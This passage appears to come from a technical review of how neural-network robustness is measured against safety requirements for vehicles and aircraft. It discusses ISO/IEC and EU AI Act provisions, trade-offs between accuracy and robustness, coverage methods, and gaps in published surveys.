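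A team can also measure how far performance drops between normal and abnormal conditions. Suppose a network gets 98 per cent of clear images and 95 per cent of foggy ones right, and the threshold for the drop is 4 percentage points. Two years later, after changes to road markings and vehicle designs, the figures are 91 and 88 per cent. The drop is still 3 points, so the network passes again, although it now makes more than four times as many errors in clear weather. The draft treats ordinary performance separately from robustness, and a sensible team would set a limit for both. But a team that only reapplied the same threshold, as the draft requires, would not detect the decline.

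The normal and abnormal images must differ mainly in the condition under test. Ideally they form minimal pairs, such as the same street with and without fog. A team can make such pairs by adding artificial fog to clear images, but real foggy images rarely have a matching image without fog.

The draft also gives the example of retraining a network on many resampled versions of its data and checking whether performance varies. This tests the training method, but a car runs only one of the resulting networks, and the variation among the others does not show whether that one is safe.

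### The clause on statistical reliability engineering

One clause of the draft takes its approach from reliability engineering. The team sets a critical probability in advance, then estimates the probability that the network will violate a robustness property. The network passes if the estimate is below the critical value. For rare violations, the draft refers to simulation methods like the multilevel splitting that Zhao's and Dong's groups used. ISO/IEC warns that these methods are not sound, meaning they can miss violations, although they can explore more of the input space than a proof can and may find counterexamples.

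This improves on the other methods because the threshold is a probability, like a target in safety engineering. However, the two probabilities refer to different events. The clause concerns local robustness, so its probability applies to changes around a given input, drawn from a distribution the team chooses. Suppose a team uses the figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴ from the runway example and tests 1,000 images of signs. On 50 of them, the network misses the sign both with and without noise. If the property is stability, all 1,000 images can pass, even though the network misses 5 per cent of the signs.

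The same clause includes two measures of a network's uncertainty. One is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all possible answers i

where pᵢ is the confidence the network assigns to answer i. With two possible answers, an even split gives an entropy of 1 and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.08. The draft treats low entropy across all predictions as a suggestion of higher robustness. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.99 would therefore do better than a good detector that becomes unsure in fog.

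The other measure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network many times with different neurons switched off at random, and calculates how much the answers vary. Low variation counts as robust. ISO/IEC notes that the repetitions make this method slow. Both measures could help determine when a system should slow down or hand over control, but neither gives the probability that an answer is wrong, let alone dangerous.

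### Standards for cars, aircraft and functional safety

ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It is in force as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires. Developers must trace the vehicle's existing safety requirements down to the AI components, but Nolte and colleagues found no specific method in the document for doing so. It also includes processes for monitoring the AI's performance throughout the vehicle's life.

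ISO/PAS 8800 provides for a safety target and measures of the network's performance, but each manufacturer has to work out how the two are related. Nolte and colleagues cite Troubitsyna and colleagues, who call for urgent research on this relation, which would require safety engineers and AI engineers to work together closely.

In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to define measures of the network's performance and reliability as part of a safety assessment. This ties the measures to the safety assessment more closely than ISO/IEC 24029 does, and aviation has the advantage of existing limits for each severity of failure. But applicants still choose the measures and their values, and the guidance is not legally binding. SAE International and EUROCAE have not finished their joint industry standard.

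ISO and IEC began their work on functional safety and AI with an overview, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. As a technical report, it sets no requirements and therefore no target for a robustness measure. The planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in preparation in 2025, matters more because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 accepts class II AI software only in combination with it. IEC 61508 already has numerical targets, so the new specification would be a natural place to explain how a network's measured errors count towards them.

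### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as safety engineers do, and places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems. Tamponi and colleagues summarise Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training. The article contains no thresholds and leaves measurement methods to later work. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but the providers choose them.

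Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which are regulated under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. The Act obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws. Article 15 does apply to AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or gas.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

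Providers will need the extra time because the standards that should explain their duties are also late. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request to produce such standards by 30 April 2025. By late 2025, according to Tamponi and colleagues, the two bodies expected to finish in early 2026, and their AI committee had 25 projects under way and 15 published documents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) also describes the harmonised standards as unfinished.

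Buscemi and colleagues try to translate the AI Act into checks that an auditor can carry out. They list seven for Article 15: stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberate fault injection, backup components, simulated attacks, a way to hand control to a person, and calibration. Most of these confirm that a safeguard exists or that a test has taken place. For instance, the auditor checks whether the provider has simulated attacks, but the list sets no limit on how many may succeed. Calibration comes closest to a measurement. A network is well calibrated if it is right about 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and the auditor reviews whether confidence and performance are "appropriately aligned". The checks make it easier to compare providers' paperwork, which was one of their aims, but a provider could complete all seven without stating how often its system fails.

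### The proposal for layered standards

Tamponi and colleagues argue that standards for AI in general cannot give Article 15 a usable meaning. They point to a tension in a report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which calls for a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors but are also clear enough for specific uses. The Commission is less restrictive in its formal request to the standards bodies. It asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them, and allows specifications for particular uses.

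As their main illustration, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of networks that read medical images. In one, researchers tested a network for kidney cancer against six kinds of attack. In the other, researchers trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context lead to very different assessments.

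Although the two groups ran different tests, the example does not show that the two uses required them. The kidney study also took its training and test images from different sources, so a shift between hospitals was relevant there too. A hospital buying either network would want to know how it performs on its own patients. Tests in published studies partly reflect what the researchers wanted to investigate, which is a reason to derive the list of perturbations from a hazard analysis instead.

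As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. A general standard would define terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the perturbations that matter, their causes and possible countermeasures. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of good practice, to which providers could add new methods and their own experience. It would include recommended benchmarks and *sandboxes*, in which developers test systems in realistic conditions under an authority's supervision. The repository could change faster than a standard, which matters because benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

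The layers would make it harder for a provider to test against noise and ignore fog, but they would help less with setting thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues want stricter tolerances where the risk is higher and refer to earlier calls for guidance on setting them, but they don't explain how to calculate one. A repository of accepted practice would tend to record what current networks achieve. Providers who contribute would also have an interest in tests that their own systems pass, so the entries would need independent review.

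### Whether a standard should set the value

There is a good case for leaving the value of a threshold open, because a single number for all detectors would be too strict for some and dangerously lax for others. Suppose a standard allowed every detector to lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy in fog. A 2-point loss would add 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate where 1 per cent of images are foggy, but 0.6 points where 30 per cent are. The acceptable error also depends on the surrounding system. In Pai's example, a network could miss 12 per cent of images if the program needed 6 detections out of 12, but only 8 per cent if it needed 7.

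This argument is against a universal value, but a standard could still require a method for finding the value. IEC 61508 gives the team a way to derive a valve's failure probability from the hazard, without prescribing one for every valve. A standard for neural networks could similarly require developers to start from a tolerable frequency of harm and derive a limit on dangerous errors in stated operating conditions. It could also set the confidence level that tests must reach, so that a network with a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁴ couldn't pass after only 100 tests.

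Such a rule would not suit every system under the AI Act, which also covers the marking of school exams, where nobody has agreed how often unfair grades can be tolerated. It would be hard to apply to automated cars while researchers still disagree about how to measure the safety of the whole vehicle. A standard for a narrow task such as detecting airport signs could adopt the rule much sooner, because aviation authorities have already set the permitted failure rates that the calculation starts from.

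## Why improvement needs a valid measure

A development team without a valid measure cannot tell whether a change to a network has made the system safer. Hyatt and Lee (2019) wrote in *Requirements for Developing Robust Neural Networks* that developers usually train a network, check its accuracy, and try another design if the result disappoints, so they base every major decision on one number. Hyatt and Lee wanted developers to also set robustness standards in advance, and to redesign and retrain any network that failed them. But they hesitated to recommend a particular robustness metric, because any choice would be somewhat ad hoc without a complete theory of machine learning.

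Structured improvement follows a loop of six stages. A car maker's pedestrian detector might miss people mostly at night, while the maker measures robustness as average accuracy on daytime images with artificial noise, blur and fog.

| Stage | What the team should do | What the car maker does |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Limit dangerous misses in the operating domain | Requires an average score of 95 per cent |
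| Measure | Estimate how often such misses occur | Gets 93 per cent |
| Locate the weakness | Find the conditions with the most dangerous misses | Finds that noisy images score lowest |
| Change the data or the model | Collect examples of those conditions, or redesign the network | Adds noisy daytime images to the training data |
| Measure again | Check that dangerous misses have become rarer | Gets 96 per cent |
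| Check for losses elsewhere | Compare both versions in every condition | Finds no loss in noise, blur or fog |

The detector now meets its requirement, but it may miss more people at night than before. Repeating the loop would not reveal this, because every stage relies on the same score.

In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) outlined a similar process for automated driving. They listed typical shortcomings of networks and mechanisms for reducing them, and relied on evaluation metrics to confirm that the mechanisms worked. They left the links between particular shortcomings and particular mechanisms to future work.

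### Gains on one score, losses on another

A faulty score can do harm because improving one score can worsen another. Researchers have known since at least 2018 that training a network to withstand attacks can lower its ordinary accuracy. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured this effect on ResNet-50, a common image network. They trained it further on images that an attack had altered. They also trained a version using labels that recorded the alteration as well as the object.

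| Further training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 58.1% | 94.1% |
| Adversarial | 32.2% | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Adversarial, with extended labels | 26.7% | 66.4% | 32.7% |

Adversarial training cut the error under attack by 24 percentage points, but the network also made 50% more errors on clean images. A team that looked only at the error under attack would count this as a success, even for a car that drives in fog every winter and is never attacked.

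*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The attack-trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the images and the type of attack. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. Bunzel criticizes papers on robust networks for almost never reporting the accuracy of the ordinary version. Without that figure, readers cannot carry out the last stage of the loop.

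Bunzel's data also cast doubt on the 32.7 per cent in the table. That figure means the network kept 67 per cent of its answers right under attack, whereas the ImageNet networks on the leaderboard managed 26 to 64 per cent against changes about half as large (assuming both studies measure size on the same scale). Amerehi and Healy used one attack, while RobustBench combines four, so their attack may have missed many of the errors. In that case, the extended labels improved the score more than they improved the network.

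The effect of a change can differ between networks too. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that giving unaltered images more weight in training slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images for both networks tested. Under the strongest attack, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for the smaller network and fell by 1.6 points for the larger one.

The largest of these comparisons, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), rated 326 image networks on nine qualities. More training data improved most of the qualities but made transformers, one of the main types of network, less robust to attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy but raised the score for robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches and silhouettes. That score is a ratio to accuracy on ordinary images, so it can rise simply because that accuracy falls. Hesse and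 colleagues call all their tests proxies.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that one network kept 96 per cent of its clean-image performance on corrupted medical images, while another kept 92 per cent. The second network still ranked first on the corrupted images because it had performed better on the clean ones.

### Trade-offs between kinds of corruption

Improving a network's resistance to one corruption can weaken its resistance to another. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), fog mostly alters the coarse patterns in an image. Removing those patterns improved accuracy in fog by up to 40 per cent but made the networks depend on fine detail, which blur destroys.

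*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary network with a "push-pull" network, whose design imitates inhibition in biological vision, on images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption. The push-pull network had the higher average accuracy, 70.3 per cent against 68.3, but all of the gain came from four kinds of noise, on which it was 14 points better. It did worse on 12 of the other 15 corruptions, including fog (64.9 against 70.8 per cent), and on clean images (82.6 against 84.8).

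If nine in ten of a camera's images were clean and the rest foggy, switching to the push-pull network would lower accuracy from 83.4 to 80.9 per cent. If the rest were noisy instead, the switch would raise accuracy once noisy images made up more than about 14 per cent of the total. The better choice therefore depends on the operational profile, as it did for the two networks in clear weather and fog. The study does not report how much results varied between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

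Some changes improve accuracy on one kind of corrupted image with little loss on others. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put patches of random noise on training images. Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 21.7 to 48.7 per cent, clean accuracy rose slightly, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.8 points on any type of corruption. In another experiment, they trained a network on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was 46.6 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for a network with ordinary training. These averages don't show that it was 3.8 points better on images with altered contrast and 2.5 points worse on images with Gaussian noise.

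*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports gains on clean, corrupted and unfamiliar images together, except that one combination of methods raised clean error by 0.2 points. Trade-offs, though common, are therefore not inevitable, and a team has to test for them after each change.

### The dependability metrics of 2018

Using several measures can help catch hidden losses. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposed eight for automated driving, meant to cover robustness, interpretability, correctness and completeness (whether the data include all the important scenarios). Most came with advice on how to raise the score, so the set was an early version of the loop.

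The scenario coverage metric counts pairs of conditions. Three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes form 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. An image of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curving tarmac road in rain together cover 6 of them. Adding an image of a curving muddy road under cloud raises the score from 6/21 to 9/21. Counting pairs keeps the table small, since ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs.

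Another metric finds the largest drop in the network's confidence that an alteration causes for each image, and averages these drops. In the paper's example, an attack lowers the probability of "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, a drop of 0.22. A further check tests whether the network's decision depends on pixels that belong to the object. A weighted error count penalises mistakes by severity, with the largest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for empty background.

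The weighted count comes closest to what safety engineers need, although the paper gives its weights only as plus signs. Scenario coverage describes the data, not the network, so nine well-chosen images cover all 21 pairs even if the network gets every one wrong. Cheng and colleagues said their ultimate goal was a complete and validated set of metrics. Validating it would require showing that better values are associated with fewer dangerous failures.

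Later that year, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) presented *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox that includes the metrics. They say that a proprietary version helped to improve a motorway driving component developed by Audi. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020) describes two further uses, including Ubotica's network for detecting diabetic eye disease. When developers followed the kit's recommendations, the network scored better on the metrics, became faster and more accurate, and used less memory.

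The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but it is not the same as a reduction in dangerous failures, and better scores on the metrics cannot show that the metrics are valid. Cheng and Ruess, two members of the 2018 team, later worked on reshaping test sets to match operational data, which addresses the missing operational profile more directly.

### A requirement for each situation

A coverage table is more useful if each row includes a requirement that the network can pass or fail. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose such a table for car cameras. Their three-stage method is the most developed attempt to guide improvement without starting from a failure rate.

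1. Experts list the factors that can degrade the camera's images, such as a scratched lens or low light. They give each factor a few states (for example none, low and high) and note which factors occur together. The paper lists 22 factors in five groups.
2. They combine the states within each group and remove impossible combinations. The groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows.
3. They attach a performance requirement to the rows. In the paper's example, a car is 50 metres from a crossing, and its detector must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near it under the conditions in a given row.

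In the group for wear and damage in use, for instance, the first row is a camera in normal condition and the last is a camera that is out of place, dirty, badly scratched and heavily obstructed after an impact.

A team could test the detector on each row. A failure on one row would show where the detector is weak, and retesting every row after a change would show whether it had become worse on others. A row for low light would have revealed the car maker's problem with night images at the start.

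Shahbeigi and colleagues have not yet tested a detector this way. The crossing example only illustrates the form of a requirement, and the expert consultation is hypothetical. Their list leaves out factors that only delay or drop images, as well as unusual cases such as reflections that create ghost objects.

The number of rows is a bigger obstacle. Keeping the five groups separate gives 252 rows, but none of them combines a scratched lens with low light, because these belong to different groups. Combining all the groups gives about 81 million rows, and the paper leaves the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Stricter pruning would help a little. The 108 rows for wear and damage reflect only one of the three dependencies the paper lists within that group, and applying all three strictly would leave 70.

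The definitions also need work, because the paper defines a high level of lens scratching as "impairing object detection". A row with such a scratch therefore requires the detector to work in a condition that, by definition, impairs detection. Defining the level physically, such as by how much of the lens the scratches cover, would avoid this.

Finally, the example sets no limit on how often the detector may miss a pedestrian. To show a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ in each of the 252 rows, a team would have to run about 15,000 independent tests per row without a miss, or 3.8 million in all. The method organises the improvement loop well but leaves the team to supply the measure.

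### Testing the risky slices

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tried a related idea on 1,000 images from real traffic. A program tagged images that seemed to belong to risky groups, or slices, such as small pedestrians or people close to vehicles. It then chose the 200 images with the highest risk scores. The detector missed at least one pedestrian in 98.5 per cent of them, compared with 34.0 per cent of 200 images chosen at random.

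Much of this difference comes from how Hüger counted missed pedestrians. A miss counted only if the image belonged to a risky slice, and only 366 of the 1,000 images did. A random selection could therefore score no more than about 37 per cent on average, however many pedestrians the detector missed in the others.

In the experiment, the same detector found 4.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the random images and 12.7 per cent in the risky ones. Hüger warns that the rise does not mean better robustness, and attributes it to the risky images containing more pedestrians and to the detector reporting someone in more of those images. A team that changed its test images between two versions of a network could easily mistake such a rise for progress.

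Some slices had hardly any images. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes and three showed glare, and none of the glare images reached the final 200. Hüger's rule is to report the results anyway and state which slices have too little evidence. By following it, the car maker would have learned that it lacked night images. But the rule works only for slices that somebody has named. Several of Hüger's tags also came from a detector's output, so an image could not be tagged as risky because of pedestrians that the detector missed.

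### Noise limits for different manoeuvres

A network can also fail rarely in a situation but badly when it does. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studied this in Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model that plans a path from camera images and explains its decision in words. The study ran the model on 1,996 real driving clips under each of eight conditions, for a total of 15,968 tests: four strengths of random noise (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), two levels of fog, darker images, and brighter images.

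The error was the planned path's average distance from the path actually driven, over its 64 points. The noise limit was the strongest noise at which this error stayed within 15 per cent of its value on clean images. For all the clips together, the limit was 50.

For the 5,443 tests in which the model's explanation changed, they then measured how far the altered images had moved the planned path. They used a statistical model to sort these shifts into six bands. In the table, "severe" means the two bands with the largest shifts. The last column is the severe share multiplied by the share of tests in which the explanation changed.

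| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit (σ) | Severe, among changed explanations | Severe, among all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |

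A team would start with lane keeping and following if it ranked manoeuvres by noise limit, but with stop signals and intersections if it ranked them by severity, because a changed decision there can mean driving on instead of stopping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore want the description of the operating domain to include both a noise limit and a severity figure for each manoeuvre.

The evidence that noise limits differ between manoeuvres is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval for every manoeuvre includes both 50 and 70. On the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the model missed an overall limit of 70 by only 5 millimetres, because its average error was 2.214 metres and the maximum permitted was 2.209. A seventh manoeuvre, nudging to the right, had a limit of 30, but that figure is based on only seven clips.

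The 15 per cent rule also allows a larger increase in error where the model was already less accurate. Error can grow by 37 centimetres at stop signals but by only 20 centimetres in lane keeping. A limit in centimetres, based on the space available on the road, would make more sense for safety.

The difference in severity is larger and remains when all the tests are counted. But the study used one model and one collection of clips, both from NVIDIA, where Priyadershi and Frtunikj work. A large shift in the path does not necessarily mean a collision, and the study gives the eight conditions equal weight regardless of how often they occur. The results could help a team decide where to look for dangerous failures, but not estimate how many to expect.

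### Improving a system without a failure rate

Engineers often make systems safer without knowing exactly how safe they are, by adding backup components, restricting where the systems may operate and learning from incidents. If these methods work without a valid measure, the fifth step is wrong.

Redundancy, one of the mechanisms that Sämann and colleagues recommend, can reduce misses because one sensor may detect what another does not. Suppose a car brakes when its camera reports a pedestrian, and the maker adds a radar that can also trigger the brakes. The car still reacts to everyone the camera detects, so the radar cannot increase the number of missed pedestrians, whatever its failure rate. However, the radar's false alarms will cause more needless braking, and the vehicle behind may hit the car. To tell whether the total danger has fallen, the maker needs at least rough estimates of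 how often the radar prevents a miss and how often it causes a collision. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the two sensors may miss the same people.

Restricting the domain requires less information. If a maker disables automated driving in fog, the system's failures in fog disappear, as long as the car recognises fog and hands over control safely. The maker only has to know that fog is more dangerous for the system than for the human who takes over.

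Incidents reveal failures that matter and come from the real operational profile. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) describes a similar approach with a simulated robot. The researchers used harmful failures from testing to design a separate safety function, which in one example reduced harmful failures by a factor of 700. But they could also distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones and predict the probability of each in stated operating conditions. Their success relied on this kind of measure, which is usually missing. On the road, many failures never enter an incident record. And if a team responds to an incident by retraining the network, the new weights may cause errors on inputs that the old version handled correctly.

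Comparing two versions of a network takes less information than measuring either one, which is the best reply to the fifth step. Suppose an aircraft maker records 100,000 approaches to runway signs, using the aircraft's position to decide when to record, and runs the old and new versions on all of them. The two versions disagree about the sign on 20 approaches. A person labels those 20, but not the other 99,980, and finds that the new version was right in 17. If the versions were equally good and the approaches independent, a result at least this favourable to the new version would occur only about once in 800 comparisons. The new version gets about 14 fewer signs wrong per 100,000 approaches.

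The fifth step is therefore too strong as worded. To improve a system, a team needs a measure that reliably shows whether dangerous failures have become more or less frequent, which is easier to get than a failure rate. An average over artificial corruptions does not show this, as the push-pull network demonstrated, nor does accuracy under attack show it for ordinary operation. The comparison on recorded approaches does, provided the recordings represent real use. It does not give a failure rate, because both versions might also have lost the same 1,000 signs, and the 20 disagreements would not show this.

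## What surveys of neural-network robustness leave unresolved

The argument for a gap between robustness scores and safety requirements has so far rested on individual studies, which may not be typical of the field. Surveys offer a check because they classify papers selected by stated rules. But a survey can leave a question open either because the reviewers never asked it or because the papers contain no answer. Rereading the same papers may answer the first kind of question, but the second kind requires new data.

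### Gaps in the mapping to IEC 61508

Zhang and Li reviewed how researchers test and verify control software that relies on neural networks. They searched six digital libraries for papers from 2011 to 2018 and found 950, of which 27 met their criteria. They added 56 more from the reference lists of those 27, for a total of 83. Because they found two thirds of the papers through citations, they could easily have missed a little-cited line of work.

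One survey lists 17 papers under the theme of robustness, in four groups that all concern adversarial examples. Its definition of robustness also covers inputs that are wrong by accident, but none of the groups deals mainly with these.

Zhang and Li then compared the papers with IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard that covers software. They took nine properties that the standard expects of safety software and its tests, and noted which papers contribute to each property at four stages of development. The table gives the number of papers, some of which count more than once. A dash means the mapping does not use the property at that stage.

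| Property | Architecture design | Module testing | Integration with hardware | Software verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Correctness | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Repeatability | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Precisely defined test configuration | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom from built-in design faults | 10 | – | – | – |
| Understandability | 31 | – | – | – |
| Verifiable and testable design | 2 | – | – | – |
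| Fault tolerance | 5 | – | – | – |
| Defence against common cause failure | 0 | – | – | – |

Eight of the 19 combinations have no papers. No paper addresses precisely defined test configurations, which would specify the version, hardware and settings for a test. Only three papers contribute to repeatability, and all three use automatic test generators, whose test cases may be biased.

Both properties matter when estimating a failure rate. Running 15,000 tests without a failure supports an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ only if the system stays the same throughout. If nobody records which weights and camera settings the testers used, readers cannot tell which system the limit applies to. However, the zeros only show what researchers chose to study, and a paper about attacks on networks may still describe its own test set-up in full.

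The lack of papers on common cause failure is more worrying. Such a failure occurs when one event causes several redundant components to fail. Zhang and Li give the example of DeepXplore, a tool that runs several networks on the same input and checks for disagreements. If a faulty sensor makes all the networks give the same wrong answer, DeepXplore can't detect the error. The five stop-sign detectors that NIST researchers compared have the same weakness.

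Understandability was the subject of 31 papers, by far the most of any topic. Zhang and Li consider 25 of them not meaningful for safety assurance because they explain single decisions or visualise a network's layers. They see more promise in the other six, which try to explain a network's overall logic, for example by converting the network into a decision tree. Most of those methods had worked only on small networks or specific types of network.

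The mapping could reveal which of the nine properties were neglected. None of the nine is a failure rate, however, so the mapping had no row for a paper that estimated how often a network fails dangerously.

### How the search rules affect the results

Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, asked what makes neural networks difficult to use where errors can cause harm, and which engineering methods help. They searched one database, Scopus, in September 2018 and kept 43 of 885 documents. They excluded systems with a separate safety channel, reasoning that the network's errors would then not be critical, and applications whose developers reported no problem with using a network. They excluded another 28 documents because they could not obtain the full text.

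Adler's team extracted ten challenges and 54 methods from the papers it reviewed. Those papers linked only one of the methods to attacks on networks, although Zhang and Li had found 17 papers about adversarial examples from almost the same period. The two teams counted different things, but their rules for selecting papers probably explain much of the difference. Adler's team accepted only peer-reviewed papers that mentioned safety, certification or a similar term in the title, abstract or keywords. Zhang and Li followed reference lists and included 25 preprints. A low count in a survey may therefore reflect the search method more than the amount of research.

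Adler and colleagues did look beyond development. Their list of challenges includes "runtime safety", for which they give eight methods from the literature, and noise in real-world data, for which they give seven. But at least three of the eight runtime-safety methods are meant for networks that keep changing in use, so they would not help with a camera network whose weights are frozen. Only one of the 54 descriptions mentions a probability of failure, and it refers to a 2004 method that estimates this probability by random sampling.

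Every challenge had at least one method, but Adler and colleagues state that judging whether the methods are good enough was beyond the scope of their work.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020. They grouped the papers into six areas: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, direct proposals for certification, and safety in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They found that the data and types of model researchers used varied too little, and that researchers mostly studied the six areas separately.

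This separation makes it harder to calculate a failure rate. Suppose one group finds that a network makes dangerous errors on 0.1 per cent of images, and another finds that a monitor catches 90 per cent of a different network's errors. The rate of undetected dangerous errors would be 0.01 per cent of images only if the monitor also caught 90 per cent of the first network's dangerous errors. It may miss exactly the errors that the first network tends to make, so somebody has to test the two components together.

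The survey by Wang and colleagues is the largest. They searched more than 3,000 documents from 1975 to 2023 and analysed over 400 papers, including 30 reviews and 15 standards, to find out how researchers assess the robustness of image classifiers. They classified the definitions, scores and methods, and called for standard certification procedures or widely accepted benchmarks. They also observed that researchers mostly assess the trained model without the system around it. Their reference list has 168 entries, so it omits more than half of the papers they analysed, and readers cannot identify those papers.

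Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, in their survey of safety-critical AI, came closer to the safety engineers' question when they compared ordinary machine-learning accuracy with the strictest hourly failure rates. Tocchetti and colleagues published a survey of robustness from a human-centred perspective in 2025. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), that survey sorts earlier work into ways of improving robustness, ways of evaluating it and studies of particular applications. Owotogbe's team cite it for about half of their own audit requirements, but for none of those on reassessing, monitoring or logging a system in use. This is only weak evidence that the human-centred survey concentrates on development, because Owotogbe's team may have had better sources for the other requirements.

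### Coverage of operation, labels and targets

The table shows how fully six of the surveys cover what a team needs to measure a failure rate in use and compare it with a safety target, and whether they go beyond image classification. A dash means that the survey may or may not cover the topic.

| Survey | Operation after deployment | Unlabelled data | Operational profile | Safety targets | Beyond image classification |
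|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues | Yes: methods for runtime safety | In part: networks that check each other | In part: spread of training data over the operating domain | In part: safety goals broken down into performance requirements | Yes |
| Zhang and Li | In part: run-time monitors | In part: networks that check each other | In part: coverage of usage scenarios | In part: safety integrity properties | Yes |
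| Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes: hourly failure rates | Yes |
| Tambon and colleagues | In part: uncertainty and out-of-distribution inputs | – | – | In part: risk levels in existing standards | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | In part: data that change between development and use | In part: local robustness | – | – | No |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Yes: reassessment, monitoring and logging | No | In part: coverage of operating conditions | In part: stated acceptance criteria | Yes |

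The entries for the operational profile all concern coverage, which gives less information than frequency. A test set with ten snow images covers snow whether it snows one day a year or a hundred. Coverage helps a team find failures, but it is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

The entries for unlabelled data are also limited, because neither agreement between networks nor local robustness shows that an answer is right.

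### Unasked questions and missing data

Zhang and Li recorded such things as each paper's goal, technique, contribution and limitations. Adler and colleagues recorded challenges, methods and applications. Neither survey recorded whether the test conditions occurred in realistic proportions, whether the researchers separated dangerous errors from harmless ones, or whether they derived their pass mark from a hazard. A team could reread the same papers for these three facts to learn how much of the literature could, in principle, support a failure rate, which the counts above do not show.

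Rereading these papers would not settle other questions, such as how often their networks would fail dangerously in service. Zhang and Li classify 51 of their 83 papers as testing a method only in experiments or simulations, and another six as proposing one without an empirical test. The remaining 26 evaluated a method in practice, but showing that a method works in practice does not establish a failure rate.

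Even tests outside the laboratory may lack a test oracle, an independent means of telling whether an output is right. Zhang and Li mention a study that included flight tests, without an oracle, of a robot that could predict when its own controller would fail. They also warn that several tools for generating test images, including DeepXplore, cannot guarantee that the images reflect real driving scenes.

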